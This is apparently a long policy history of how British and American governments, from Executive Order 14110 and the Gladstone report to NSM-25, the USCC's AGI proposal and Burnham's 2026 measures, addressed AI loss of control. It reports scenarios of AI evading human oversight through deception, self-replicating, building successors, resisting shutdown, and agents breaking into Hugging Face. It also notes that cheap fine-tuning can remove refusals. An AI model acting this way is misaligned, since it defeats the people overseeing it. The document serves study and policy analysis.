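Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, the same summer that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He gave Narayan, by then the minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table, according to Narayan's 12 October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

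That day the government included loss of control in a package of national security measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This is broader in one way than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, since it would cover an agent that evades its monitors for an hour before someone stops it. It is also narrower, because it leaves out passive loss of control, in which no AI evades oversight.

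Narayan (2026) announced two pieces of work in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the culture ministry would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also "considering" how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could protect essential services against loss of control, for example through reports of near misses. Narayan promised more on the response plans "in the weeks and months ahead" but set no date for either piece of work.

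Narayan's immediate action was to extend a cyber defence programme after two pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments.

He also said ministers had been working with AI companies and the US government so that the AI Security Institute could "retain access" to models before their release. The institute knows more about loss of control than any other part of the British state, but it depends on companies and a foreign government to be able to test new models before release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

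At the end of November the institute's directors warned the Prime Minister that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, in a letter published as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

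Burnham read the main conclusion, including its caveat, to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. His own words were stronger. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

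- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail combines alignment with something close to governability, and applies both well beyond the armed forces. Burnham also asked the AI Security Institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This task is assigned to a named body and has a deadline, so it comes closer to the fourth level of the scale than anything before it in the British documents. But the institute only has to produce proposals for other governments to discuss.

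Most of the firm domestic measures Burnham announced that day were about attackers. A week earlier, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said AI had probably helped the attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* warned the same month of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The Prime Minister's Office said the cyber bill would toughen rules for essential services and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also announced an amendment committing to review whether the rules should cover the government's own services. Its account of the bill did not mention the protections against loss of control that Narayan had been considering in October.

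Burnham's compact will also need support from countries with their own AI companies to protect. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, so they might accept a general statement that people should stay in control. The third guardrail is much more demanding, because outside experts would have to examine either country's most valuable technology. British ministers had to negotiate just to keep their own institute's access to American models.

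## 2023 and 2024: the Biden order, the extinction warning and the first national security memorandum

### Executive Order 14110

Two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, President Biden signed an order that brought the worry about control into American policy, though the relevant part is easy to miss. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers dozens of subjects, from visas for engineers to health care for veterans. In the opening paragraphs, Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, bias and disinformation, put people out of work and endanger national security. He added that what an AI system does depends on its data and on the principles of its builders and users. That explanation leaves out disasters that are not caused by bad principles or bad data.

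The worry appears instead in the order's definitions. Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), works in many contexts, and is very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

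Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 weapons directive, explained the order's words about easy modification in notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training that costs a few hundred dollars can often remove the refusals.

The drafters didn't say who does the evading. An AI might hide what it is doing from its developers, or a criminal might use an AI to hide from the authorities. The first two examples are about what people could do with a model, which favours the second reading. But "human control" would be an odd name for what a criminal escapes, so the first reading seems more natural. On that reading, the definition covers the ability to undermine human control, which is one of three things Bengio and colleagues think a loss of control requires. It doesn't cover the other two, whether a system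 tends to use that ability and whether it has the chance to.

#### Why the definition matters more than the preface

The order's preface imposed no obligations, but Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use models or intended to. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the models against theft, who held the finished models, and the results of safety tests.

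Companies therefore had a practical reason to ask whether their models could deceive people, and an official was legally entitled to the answer. Definitions tend to be argued over more than introductions because every clause creates work for somebody, so the phrase about evading human control probably survived because someone inside the government defended it. Among the main American documents since 2012, the order was the first to connect something close to loss of control with a named official and a deadline, which is the fourth level of the scale.

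The connection was loose, though, because until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. In practice the amount of computing decided who had to report, so a company had to report a harmless model above the threshold but not a deceptive one just below it.

The order also required reports on large computing clusters, the linked machines that train models, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs are slower, but the figure shows why the White House wanted to know about the machines as well as the models, since it may be too late to ask once a model exists.

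The duty to report test results was also weaker than it looks, because the order did not make anyone run a test and did not let officials stop a model that did badly. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, issued guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on a list of subjects. The list included biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", but not deception. Self-replication matters for loss of control because an AI that has copied itself elsewhere is hard to switch off.

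Elsewhere in the safety part of the order, Biden dealt mostly with misuse. He asked for studies of AI and biological weapons, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and rules for identifying foreign customers of American cloud companies. In section 4.8 he also asked his staff to draft a national security memorandum on AI within 270 days, to guide the armed forces and intelligence agencies in adopting AI and to address adversaries' use of AI against them. Biden had set the memorandum's main subjects in advance, much as Congress had done for the NSCAI, and they did not include AI that nobody controls.

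The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, because Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### The Gladstone report

While Biden's staff worked on the memorandum, a tiny consulting firm called Gladstone AI published an alarming study of AI that the US government had paid for. The brothers who ran the firm, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, had been briefing officials on AI risk since 2021. The officials mostly agreed that the risks were serious but said another department was responsible, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. In late 2021 the brothers found that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, was responsible.

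In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, which had four employees, won the $250,000 contract. It delivered a 247-page report in February 2024 and published it in March.

For *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) talked to more than two hundred people over thirteen months, in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the leading AI laboratories. Mark Beall used to work on AI at the Department of Defense. The first page carries a disclaimer that the views in the study do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government.

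#### Two dangers, one cause

Harris and colleagues named two dangers:

- **Weaponization:** somebody uses AI to design or carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks, perhaps after stealing the model from an American laboratory.
- **Loss of control:** a future AI becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They blamed a failure of alignment for this.

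This second definition is close to the strict one that Bengio and colleagues use, and it clearly reaches the third level of the four-level scale. The report also goes further than most officials in explaining how this might happen. It says that systems much more capable than those of 2024 might be uncontrollable if companies build them with the same techniques, and might be hostile to people "by default". The main reason, quoted in Egan's CNN story *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, is that an AI can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off, so a capable one will act to prevent that. Nick Bostrom had made the same argument to the Obama White House in 2016.

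The strength of this argument depends on whether real systems pursue goals that single-mindedly. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, one of the papers Gladstone cited, proves a mathematical result about agents that choose perfectly to maximise a reward. Trained neural networks don't choose perfectly, and they don't obviously maximise anything. The theorem shows that the worry is coherent, but how far it applies to a particular AI has to be tested by experiment.

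Gladstone also privately asked experts at the leading laboratories how likely it was that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, as Egan reported. No such incident occurred, but that was the more likely outcome even on the highest estimate, so it doesn't refute any of them. The estimates were still poor evidence, because Gladstone described them as informal and probably biased, and people who share their fears with researchers on catastrophic risk are not a random sample.

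Gladstone's most unusual answer to Entman's questions is its account of the cause. The White House of 2017 and the NSCAI worried mostly that a rival state might win. Harris and colleagues also worry about an arms race between countries, but in their account the "key driver" is competition among the laboratories, most of them American. Each company has a reason to put speed ahead of safety because the first to build AGI may collect most of the profits. If that is the cause, telling American companies to go faster makes both dangers worse.

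#### What Gladstone wanted

The plan has five parts:

1. In the first one to three years, the president would impose interim safeguards on developers, tighten controls on AI chips, and set up an observatory to track progress in AI.
2. Agencies would prepare for emergencies with training, warning signs to watch for and contingency plans.
3. The government would pay for research on safety and alignment, and set standards.
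4. Congress would create a regulator with the power to license advanced AI, and make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law. It would also define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.
5. Diplomats would seek an international agency to check that countries keep to similar rules, and an agreement among allies to control the supply of chips.

The fourth part attracted the most attention. Congress would make it a crime to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The regulator would set this limit, which TIME reported could be just above what GPT-4 had needed. Companies would need permission to train models above a lower limit. The government would also urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the trained numbers needed to run a model, with prison as a possible penalty.

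These limits are based on what Harris and colleagues call the "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system as good as the best existing one. In nuclear arms control, "breakout" means the time a country needs to make enough material for a bomb. In the example Harris and colleagues give, the goal is for matching GPT-4 to take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

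That could be strict. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, anyone outside the licensing system could have only about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, since eighteen months is about 47 million seconds. Biden's order set a threshold about 500 times higher, and it required companies only to report clusters above it.

Better algorithms would tighten the limit further, because the same model would need fewer operations. TIME quoted the report's admission that controlling chips might eventually become impractical for this reason. The report suggested that the regulator might explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but accepted that this could hurt American companies and might not be feasible.

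#### The response

A State Department official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the study, and stressed that it did not represent the government's views. A White House spokeswoman praised Biden's executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Her statement, as Egan quoted it, did not address Gladstone's proposals. The State Department did not answer TIME's question about whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list.

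Greg Allen, who directed the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. Its policy was to use computing thresholds to trigger transparency and other requirements, as Biden's order did, and Allen thought only an outside shock would change that. He also asked whether a ban on publishing model weights would simply move the open-source community to Europe.

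David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more sympathetic. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), he saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* predicted that chip companies would ask for proof that any given amount of computing is dangerous, and demand to see a model too dangerous to control. That is a reasonable thing to ask of people who want to make an industry's main activity a crime, but it is hard to provide because the limit is meant to stop anyone from building such a model.

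Some people had reason to question the motives behind the study. Gladstone sold briefings to government employees, and its plan called for more training of officials. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reported that Beall left the firm to start a political fund that would campaign for AI safety laws, and launched it on the day the study came out. These interests are small beside those of the companies that the plan would restrict, and they don't make its arguments wrong. But the study is weak evidence of what the State Department believed. One of the department's bureaus spent $250,000 on it, and the department did not say what it thought of the findings.

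### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the memorandum that his order had required, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. It has a public text and a classified annex, which covers subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI.

Sections 1 and 2 set out the memorandum's reasons and objectives. The objectives are for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build a stable international framework for governing AI. In section 1(c), Biden warned that misuse of AI could, among other harms, strengthen authoritarian governments and weaken democratic institutions. He added that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lack sufficient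 protections. This sentence is the main exception to the tool framing in his introduction, and it is broad enough to cover both a faulty sensor and a rogue superintelligence.

Section 3 covers AI in the United States as a whole. Section 3.1, on staying ahead, orders faster visas for experts, more computing facilities and studies of America's competitive position. Section 3.2 covers protecting American AI from foreign spies. Section 3.3, on safety, is the longest of the three.

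Section 4 covers the government's own use of AI. Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to buy and approve AI more quickly, and to manage nine kinds of risk, including bias, poor performance and leaks of classified data. Section 4.1(k) calls for a way to share information when a contractor's AI turns out to be unsafe. Section 5 calls for a strategy to promote international norms, with guidance on dealing with competitors. Section 6 creates a coordination group and requires yearly progress reports.

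In section 7 of the memorandum, Biden defined "AI safety" as reducing harm from malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and "unintended behavior", and "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage. He defined a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance. For other terms he adopted the definitions in Executive Order 14110, so the definition of "dual-use foundation model" still included the clause about evading human control. When Trump rescinded the order three months later, the memorandum still relied on its definitions.

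#### Rivals without names

In the public text of the memorandum, Biden wrote of "strategic competitors" without naming China, Russia or any other rival. He warned in section 1(f) that the United States could lose ground to them if it did not act "with responsible speed". In section 3.1 he said competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend at a level that American companies could not match without government support. In section 3.2 he judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to acquire the results of American AI research and use them for their own security.

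The Trump White House had named both China and Russia in 2017. Biden probably avoided naming China for diplomatic reasons, since his government had begun talks with China about AI risk that May. Secrecy was not the reason, because his national security adviser discussed China at length on the day Biden signed the memorandum.

#### The tests

Section 3.3 gave the leading role to the AI Safety Institute, a body that the administration had set up within NIST. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. It had to look at whether a model could:

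- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- build and release further models that have dangerous abilities like these

The last two tests come closest to testing for loss of control. "Malicious" usually implies a person with bad intentions, so the third test may have been meant for a hacker's AI agent that works without supervision. The distinction might not matter to a tester, because an agent that can break into computers on a criminal's instructions also has the skills to do it for its own reasons.

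The fourth test is whether an AI can build other dangerous AIs. This could matter if terrorists got hold of such a system, but it is also an early step towards the intelligence explosion that the Obama White House described in 2016. Officials concluded then that the prospect should have little effect on policy. In 2024, the president told a government laboratory to start measuring one of the abilities an intelligence explosion would require.

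The testing was voluntary, and the deadline for testing the two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". If the institute found that a model could do serious harm, it was to tell the developer and recommend remedies, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay a release.

Other agencies had narrower jobs. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much AI could help cyberattackers, and the Department of Energy had the same time to do so for nuclear and radiological dangers. Several agencies had to plan tests for chemical and biological threats. All of these tests were meant to show what a hostile person could do with an AI model.

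The memorandum's public text sets thirty deadlines that run from the date of signing. Section 3.3, which covers safety, has thirteen of them, more than any other part, so Biden gave safety substantial attention. But only one of the thirteen, the AI Safety Institute's test of two models, explicitly covers autonomous behaviour.

The memorandum was also badly timed. Biden left office 88 days after signing it, and only two of its thirty deadlines fell before then, for setting up a working group on procurement and a coordination group. Trump's officials inherited every deadline for testing.

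#### The five meanings of control

The word "control" appears often in NSM-25, but mostly in the phrase "controlled information", which means sensitive data. Searching the memorandum by meaning is therefore more informative than searching for the word.

| Meaning | Where it appears in NSM-25 | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | 4.2(a): a "responsible human chain of command and control"; 4.2(c)(i)(D) and (F): operators who don't understand a system or rely on it too much | Training, oversight and accountability in each agency |
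| Capture by an adversary | 3.2: theft and disruption by foreign states; 4.2(c)(i)(I): manipulation of AI systems; 7(a)(ii) and (iv): definitions of AI security and of the technical items a thief would want | Higher priority for intelligence on these threats; a list of weak points in the supply chain; cybersecurity rules |
| Supplier control | Absent. The nearest passage is 1(d), on how much expertise is in private companies | Nothing on companies that withdraw or alter a system |
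| Unintended escalation | Absent. Section 5 supports an existing declaration on responsible military AI | Nothing on crises between automated forces |
| Loss of control | Absent by name. The nearest passages are 3.3(c) and 3.3(e)(i), on testing autonomy and models that build models; 7(a)(i), on "unintended behavior"; and 7(a), which adopts the order's definitions | Voluntary tests by the AI Safety Institute |

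The memorandum covers capture by an adversary most fully, giving it a subsection with named agencies and dates. It does not address supplier control, which Trump made central to the memorandum that replaced it. In 2024 officials seem to have worried more about getting companies to work with the government than about what the companies might do once the government depended on them.

The memorandum's omission of loss of control is harder to explain, since Biden's order had come closer to addressing it a year earlier. Perhaps officials thought the definition they had adopted was enough, or discussed the subject in the annex. They may also have found it easier to get a dozen agencies to agree on "system autonomy", which sounds measurable, than on a risk that many people still associated with science fiction.

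### What the government banned itself from doing

With the memorandum, the White House published a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applies to agencies' use of AI in national security systems and divides the regulated uses into three groups. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes these as prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal employees.

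Nine uses of AI are prohibited. Five of the prohibitions protect individuals. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, to unlawfully discriminate, to infer emotions without a lawful reason, or to guess someone's religion, race or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies also may not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, use it to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight, or issue intelligence reports based only on AI without warning the reader.

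The ninth ban forbids agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* summarised this as a ban on automating the deployment of nuclear weapons, but the wording also covers the information the president receives. An agency couldn't leave warning him about incoming missiles entirely to software, even if he still gave the launch order himself. The ban therefore goes further than the NSCAI's proposal, which was about who authorises a launch.

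The ban, however, covers only uses whose "intent or purpose" is to take the human out of the loop. It would not apply if an officer had seen a warning system be right a thousand times and no longer really checked it, because she would still be in the loop on paper and nobody would have meant to remove her. Elsewhere in the framework, the White House told agencies to guard against this kind of overreliance in high-impact uses, but requiring training is much weaker than a prohibition.

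The second group, high-impact uses, comes closest to describing loss of control. It includes malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite its own code without human oversight in a way that could make it behave unexpectedly, "spread autonomously" or damage critical infrastructure. The White House meant America's own cyberweapons. A program that changes itself and spreads without supervision could plausibly escape everyone's control, including that of the agency that released it.

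The framework allows such software with conditions. Within 180 days, agencies had to start assessing the risks of each high-impact use, testing the software in realistic settings, training its operators, monitoring it, and making a person accountable for its decisions. If the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use it.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of these practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following them would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must publish the total number every year. The totals would show whether waivers became routine, but not what they were for. A self-spreading cyberweapon is the sort of system that an agency would claim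 was too urgent to delay.

The framework leaves autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. It also exempts most basic and applied research and the use of AI in controlled testing, the stage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### Race, balance or thin safeguards

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on the day it was signed. He said AI differed from earlier technologies because it was developing extremely fast, private companies were leading the work, and nobody knew where it was going. Some experts had told him that AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", perhaps well within the decade, while others expected progress to level off. He said the government had to be ready for every possibility in between.

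Sullivan had no expert consensus like the one that had reassured the Obama White House in 2016. Yet he drew no conclusion about control from the faster scenario, in which AI improves on itself. He argued mostly for speed, saying the United States had to be "faster in deploying AI" for national security than its rivals, or it might have the best team and lose because it never put that team on the field. He ended by telling the audience of future commanders and officials that together they would win "the competition for the 21st century".

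A listener could fairly take this as a speech about a race with China, and much of the memorandum supports that reading. Leadership is its first objective, and the sections on talent, chips, computing and espionage are all about keeping a lead. The Arms Control Association likewise summarised the memorandum's policies on immigration, energy and shared resources as designed to promote American leadership. But in November 2024, Congress's commission on China called for a government programme to build AGI first, which went far beyond anything Biden had ordered.

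PBS presented the rules as a balance between AI's promise and its risks, which is how the administration wanted people to see them. Sullivan argued that pursuing the promise and managing the risks hardly conflicted. He said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that agencies will adopt an AI system sooner if they trust it. His example was the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

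The railway example fits the risks that make buyers hesitate. A general who has seen a targeting system fail in trials will be slow to use it, and better testing will speed up adoption. The example fits loss of control much less well. Railway engineers knew how to stop a train, and the standards made sure that everyone had working brakes. Nobody in 2024 had a comparable method for AI systems far more capable than people. If tests had found that a model could deceive its overseers and build its own successors, the safe response might have been to stop, which would have been slower however much people trusted the technology.

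The memorandum's safety parts cover rights, the government's own mistakes and misuse by hostile people in detail. For AI that nobody controls, they offer only voluntary tests, with no consequence for a company that fails or declines. This is the best argument for thinking the safety parts thin. A defender could reply that the AI Safety Institute had to learn how to test before anyone could sensibly set limits, and that a president can do only so much without Congress. Both points are fair, but they would be stronger if the memorandum had asked anyone to work out what the limits should be.

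Biden's memorandum lasted longer than the order that produced it. Trump rescinded NSM-25 only in June 2026, when he signed its replacement, NSPM-11.

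## 2024 to 2026: Congress's China commission and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, 26 days after President Biden signed NSM-25, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to go much further and establish a crash programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission had stopped adding material to its report on 11 October, so it was not responding to the memorandum.

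### A commission about a country

Congress set up the USCC in October 2000 as a permanent body, whereas the NSCAI closed in 2021. Party leaders in Congress appoint its twelve members. Its mandate, quoted in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), is to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress on the national security implications" of America's economic relationship with China. Like the NSCAI, the USCC can only make recommendations.

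The NSCAI spent more than two years studying AI, and many of its members had built or bought AI professionally. The USCC studies China, so AI is only one of many subjects it covers, along with cheap imports, Taiwan and Hong Kong. In 2024 the commissioners heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings, one of which was on emerging technologies. The chapter on emerging technologies covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI.

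The commissioners' mandate is to look for ways China threatens the United States, so they have little reason to ask whether a technology might be dangerous in American hands.

### What the commission recommended

All twelve commissioners voted to approve the 2024 report, which has 32 recommendations, and they picked out ten as the most important. The first is that Congress should pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. They proposed two specific steps:

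- **Long contracts.** Congress would give the executive branch the money and authority to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally approves spending a year at a time, which makes it hard for a company to justify building a data centre on the strength of government orders.
- **Priority over other customers.** The Secretary of Defense would give items "in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the federal system for defence orders. A supplier has to fill a DX order ahead of all others, so a chip factory would serve the AGI project before its commercial customers.

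The priority system rests on the Defense Production Act. Biden had used the act a year earlier to find out what the most capable models could do, and the commission wanted to use it to speed up the development of better ones.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that matched a competent person at every mental task would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. One that beat the best physicists at physics and the best generals at strategy would be closer to what most people in the field call superintelligence. By its own definition, the commission was proposing to race towards a system that could outthink everyone running the programme.

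MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted the definition with "usurp" where the executive summary has "surpass". "Usurp" was almost certainly a slip, though its meaning, to seize power that belongs to someone else, fairly describes some kinds of loss of control.

### Was China racing?

The case for hurrying depends partly on whether China is hurrying too. USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) found that the Chinese Communist Party was prioritising research in AI and several other fields, with the goal of leading the world in science and technology. According to the chapter, China's progress could "tip the global balance of power" if the country overcame obstacles including American restrictions and the inefficiency of state-directed research. In the executive summary, the commissioners judged that the United States led in most of the things AI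 depends on, such as computing power, algorithms and data, but that China was advancing rapidly and had found some ways around export controls.

This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it had a crash programme for AGI. A government can spend heavily on factory robots, face recognition and chatbots without trying to build a machine that beats the best human minds at everything. The distinction matters because an American crash programme might persuade China to start one.

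The original Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent for an AGI project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to having one, but the project continued.

Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, made the main argument for speed at a hearing on the report. He said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first, The Washington Times reported. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

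In February 2025 Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". He said the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

A key claim in Kuiken's argument is that a lead in AGI would be "perpetual". Most technological leads are temporary, and America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The best reason to think AGI would be different is that an AI could do AI research, so whoever was ahead would pull further ahead. The Obama White House described this scenario, an intelligence explosion, in 2016. It gives the strongest reason to race, but it is also where winning would be most dangerous, because people seem most likely to lose control of the AI.

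### The danger the recommendation leaves out

In their recommendation on AGI, the commissioners did not name any danger from AGI itself, propose safety tests, or suggest what the programme should do if it built something it couldn't control. By writing "acquiring", they treated AGI as something a government can own, like a bomber. On the four-level scale, loss of control is rated absent from the recommendation.

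Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. The commission took the project as a model for funding and urgency, but not for this kind of caution.

The Washington Times reported the recommendation alongside the worries of Edmon Begoli, who founded an AI security research centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory that grew out of the Manhattan Project. Begoli had told the newspaper that April that he was less worried about an AI that consciously seeks to harm people than about one connected to everything and "so good at doing what it does, it can hurt us because it's misaligned". The commissioners left out misalignment, though the laboratory was already studying it.

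Foreign sabotage is another danger, as Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang argued a few months later. The commission's programme would be especially exposed to it because the commissioners announced the goal in public, whereas the original Manhattan Project was secret.

A better argument for a government programme than Kuiken's or Helberg's is that a single national project could end the competition among American laboratories, which Gladstone AI had blamed for much of the danger. Such a project could also guard its models like nuclear secrets and, if it were far enough ahead, spend more time on safety. But the commission proposed contracts with leading companies "and others" rather than a merger of the laboratories. The contracts would give the competitors more money without ending their competition.

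### AGI disappears from the public recommendations

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) no longer includes the AGI programme proposed a year earlier. It has 28 items, and none of the public ones on technology mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The major national goal was now "Quantum First" by 2030. Breaking Defense's headline was *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

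The commissioners' work on AI now concentrated on chips and robots. They wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in export-controlled chips, and they wanted Chinese customers to rent time on certain advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. The cloud companies would have to identify these customers and report suspicious activity. These measures would give the United States a supplier's control over Chinese customers, who would be dependent in the way the White House later tried to avoid in its own dealings with AI companies.

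The commissioners also proposed a task force on autonomous systems, from drones to humanoid robots. The Pentagon would "rapidly prototype and deploy" such systems, including in combat, while the State Department would lead work with allies on "autonomous weapons arms control". These aims can conflict, and the commissioners didn't say which should come first. In a separate recommendation for a drone factory, they favored fielding systems within 12 to 24 months over "deferring capability in pursuit of flawless specifications".

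AGI may have moved into Recommendation 8, which is classified. The commissioners disclosed only that it relates to "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". Alternatively, they may have thought that private companies were now spending so much on AI that a government programme was no longer needed.

The 2024 definition of AGI reappeared in March 2026 among the key concepts listed in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper on China's open models, which anyone can download. The researchers describe a loop in which open models make AI cheaper to deploy in Chinese factories, which then generate industrial data that others don't have. They warn that China could gain an advantage this way even if the United States succeeds in restricting the chips needed to train the best models.

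If they are right, being first to build the most capable model may matter less than the commission implied in 2024. China could lead in putting AI to work without ever having the best AI. But a system that surpassed the sharpest human minds at every task would probably outweigh a lead in factory data, so a lot depends on whether AGI as the commission defines it is near.

### The 2026 report and the "AI stack"

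Kuiken was the commission's vice chair by the time it released its next report, on 18 November 2026. Chapter 8 of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is titled "Silicon to Sovereignty", and its subtitle describes a Chinese bid to "control the AI stack". The "stack" is the set of layers AI depends on, from chips to models and the products built on them. "Control" here means a country's dominance of an industry, which differs from all five meanings that matter elsewhere.

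The commissioners made 30 recommendations, which Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised. They wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. They also warned that American use of Chinese open-weight models could create data and cybersecurity risks. They proposed requiring an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before anyone used such a model in critical infrastructure, in national security or with sensitive personal data.

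Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, but a short news story is weak evidence about what a long report leaves out.

According to Radio Free Asia, the commissioners proposed the permits for models from China. An independent expert would have to examine a model before an operator relied on it, and again later. This would be a sensible precaution with any powerful model that nobody fully understands.

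### The House report on Chinese models

Two days later, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into the same models. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, announced the report in the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Investigators had obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

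The chairmen compared Chinese AI to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion removing from American networks. They thought AI would be harder to remove. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and the people using those products may never learn where it came from.

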